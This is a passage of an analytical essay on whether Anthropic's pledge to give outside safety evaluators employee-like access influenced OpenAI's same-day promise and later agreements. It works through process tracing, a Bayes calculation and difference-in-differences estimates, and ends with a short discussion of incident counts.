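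*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a document on outside assessment that OpenAI published on 22 September. The document sets out four areas of work and seven principles. In it, OpenAI asks assessors to examine safety cases, which are structured arguments that the company is managing a risk adequately. Ten days is a short time to write such a document from nothing, so OpenAI had probably started thinking about it earlier. The document also allowed developers to fix problems before publication and to request redactions. These limits predate the accord, so OpenAI can't have added them only after the government offered it an easier standard.

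### Process tracing

Even with only one case, an evaluator can compare explanations through *process tracing*. For each explanation, they list the steps by which the cause would have produced the outcome, then look for the evidence each step would have left. Political scientists often use this method to study one-time decisions, such as the decision to start a war.

Traces differ in how much they can prove. If Altman was copying Anthropic, he must have known about its pledge before he made his own. Evidence that he didn't know would rule out imitation, but evidence that he did would add little, because the essay was public and he would have known about it under every explanation. This is called a *hoop test* because an explanation must pass through it to remain possible. A message from Altman telling staff to match Anthropic would be a *smoking gun*, which would strongly support imitation.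 Its absence would mean little, because companies rarely publish such messages.

To study the practice, the evaluator would trace a longer chain of events. After the pledge, someone at OpenAI had to decide how much access to offer, approach the assessors, negotiate terms and prepare the equipment. The date of the first approach matters most. If OpenAI contacted Apollo in August about embedding, Anthropic's pledge didn't start the process, though it might have sped it up or changed the terms. The assessors have their own copies of this correspondence, so the evaluator wouldn't have to rely entirely on OpenAI.

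Comparing the terms themselves can mislead. At both Anthropic and OpenAI, evaluators can tell the public whether redactions affected their conclusions. OpenAI may have copied this term from Anthropic, but the evaluators have their own reasons to demand it. Apollo calls it an essential part of its pilot, and Transluce will describe its working conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. A term that comes from the evaluators would appear at every company they work with, even if the companies ignored each other.

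### A Bayes calculation

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much a trace should change the evaluator's mind. Take as given that OpenAI promised employee-like access at some point in September. Let H be the hypothesis that it would not have done so that month without Anthropic's pledge, and let E be the fact that its promise came on the same day. Then

odds of H after seeing E = odds of H before × P(E if H is true) / P(E if H is false)

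The inputs are illustrative. Suppose the evaluator starts with a 40% probability for H. If H is true, they expect OpenAI to respond quickly or not at all, and put the chance of a same-day promise at 60%. If H is false, OpenAI was going to make the promise in September anyway, and they put the chance of a same-day promise at 10%.

(0.4 / 0.6) × (0.6 / 0.1) = 4

The odds are now 4 to 1, so the probability of H has risen from 40% to 80%.

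The 10% is the weakest input. It would be about 3% if OpenAI's date had nothing to do with Anthropic's and every day in September were equally likely. But both companies were reacting to the same news that week, and a company that had already prepared a promise might release it as soon as a rival made one.

| Chance of a same-day promise if OpenAI would have made it anyway | Probability of H |
|---|---|
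| 3% | 93% |
| 10% | 80% |
| 30% | 57% |
| 60% | 40% |

In the last row, the date is equally likely under both hypotheses, so the evaluator learns nothing from it. To choose between the rows, the evaluator would need to know how far OpenAI had got with its own plans by 11 September. The evaluator also can't count the similar wording as separate evidence, because a company that answers its rival on the same day will probably use its rival's words whether or not it had planned its own promise.

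This calculation applies only to the pledge. Even if H is true, Anthropic may not have influenced OpenAI's November agreements, because OpenAI might have made the pledge to match Anthropic and then done only what the accord required.

### Where the statistical methods stop

An exposure mapping, the rule that sorts rivals by what they were exposed to, fails here because all the major developers could read Amodei's essay on the day it came out, leaving the evaluator no unexposed rivals. Partial interference doesn't help either, because the White House brought the six signatories into one group. A randomisation test over those six, with Anthropic as the only first mover, couldn't produce a p-value below 1/6, and the first mover wasn't chosen at random.

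A difference-in-differences estimate depends on how the evaluator codes adoption. For example, they could score each company 0 before September and 1 if it has adopted by December.

| Outcome | Change at Anthropic | Change at OpenAI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise of employee-like access | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Practice, with half credit for OpenAI's pilots | +1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Employee-like access in practice | +1 | 0 | +1 |

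As in the earlier examples, each difference is the effect on Anthropic minus any effect on OpenAI, so the first row would suggest no effect even if Anthropic's decision had affected both companies equally.

A model of adoption timing will soon have the same problem here that it had with the Seoul commitments. If Google, Meta, NVIDIA and SpaceX all hire auditors in the last week of December, the deadline can fully explain the timing, whether or not the companies influenced one another. Synthetic control would need years of data from before September showing variation in outside access, and METR's exercise in February and March gives only one early measurement for four companies.

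The most useful comparison is between the terms companies adopt. Anthropic promised broad, ongoing access and publication without its editorial control, while the accord asks only for an external auditor or evaluator. If Google hired an accounting firm to check documents once a year, that would fit the accord, but the accord alone wouldn't explain a decision to give evaluators permanent desks and access to internal messages. OpenAI's pilots fall between these cases because the assessors work on site and write their own reports but have limited time and access.

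Amazon and Microsoft could also be informative, because both have published safety frameworks but neither is among the accord's six signatories. If either took on embedded evaluators, it would not be to meet a deadline it had agreed to. It would still know about the same incidents, though, and might want to prepare for a binding law, such as the federal requirement for embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed in November.

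### What the evidence supports

Anthropic probably influenced when Altman made his promise and how he worded it. No other explanation accounts as well for two rivals promising the same unusual kind of access on the same day. The evidence is weaker that Anthropic caused OpenAI to make such a promise at all that autumn, since the incidents, the political pressure and OpenAI's earlier work with outside testers might have led to one anyway.

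By December OpenAI had agreed to let outsiders see information that external evaluators don't generally get, but it had not matched the feature that set Anthropic's promise apart. Anthropic's pledge may have contributed to OpenAI's agreement, but so may the other three causes, and an evaluator can't tell from the record how much each contributed. Until the terms of the auditors' work are known, an evaluator can conclude only that Google, Meta, NVIDIA and SpaceX made a general promise to hire auditors.

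**Incidents.** Nobody can yet say whether Anthropic's pledge made its rivals' models safer. A developer that averages 10 incidents a year would expect fewer than one in the three weeks after OpenAI's announcement. Apollo's pilot would run into March 2027 even if it began on the day of the announcement.

As with any closer monitoring, the number of known incidents may well rise at first, and the public might see that rise at only one of the two companies. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so if it finds a serious failure in one, the foundation's committee will learn of it, but a public count of incidents may not include it.
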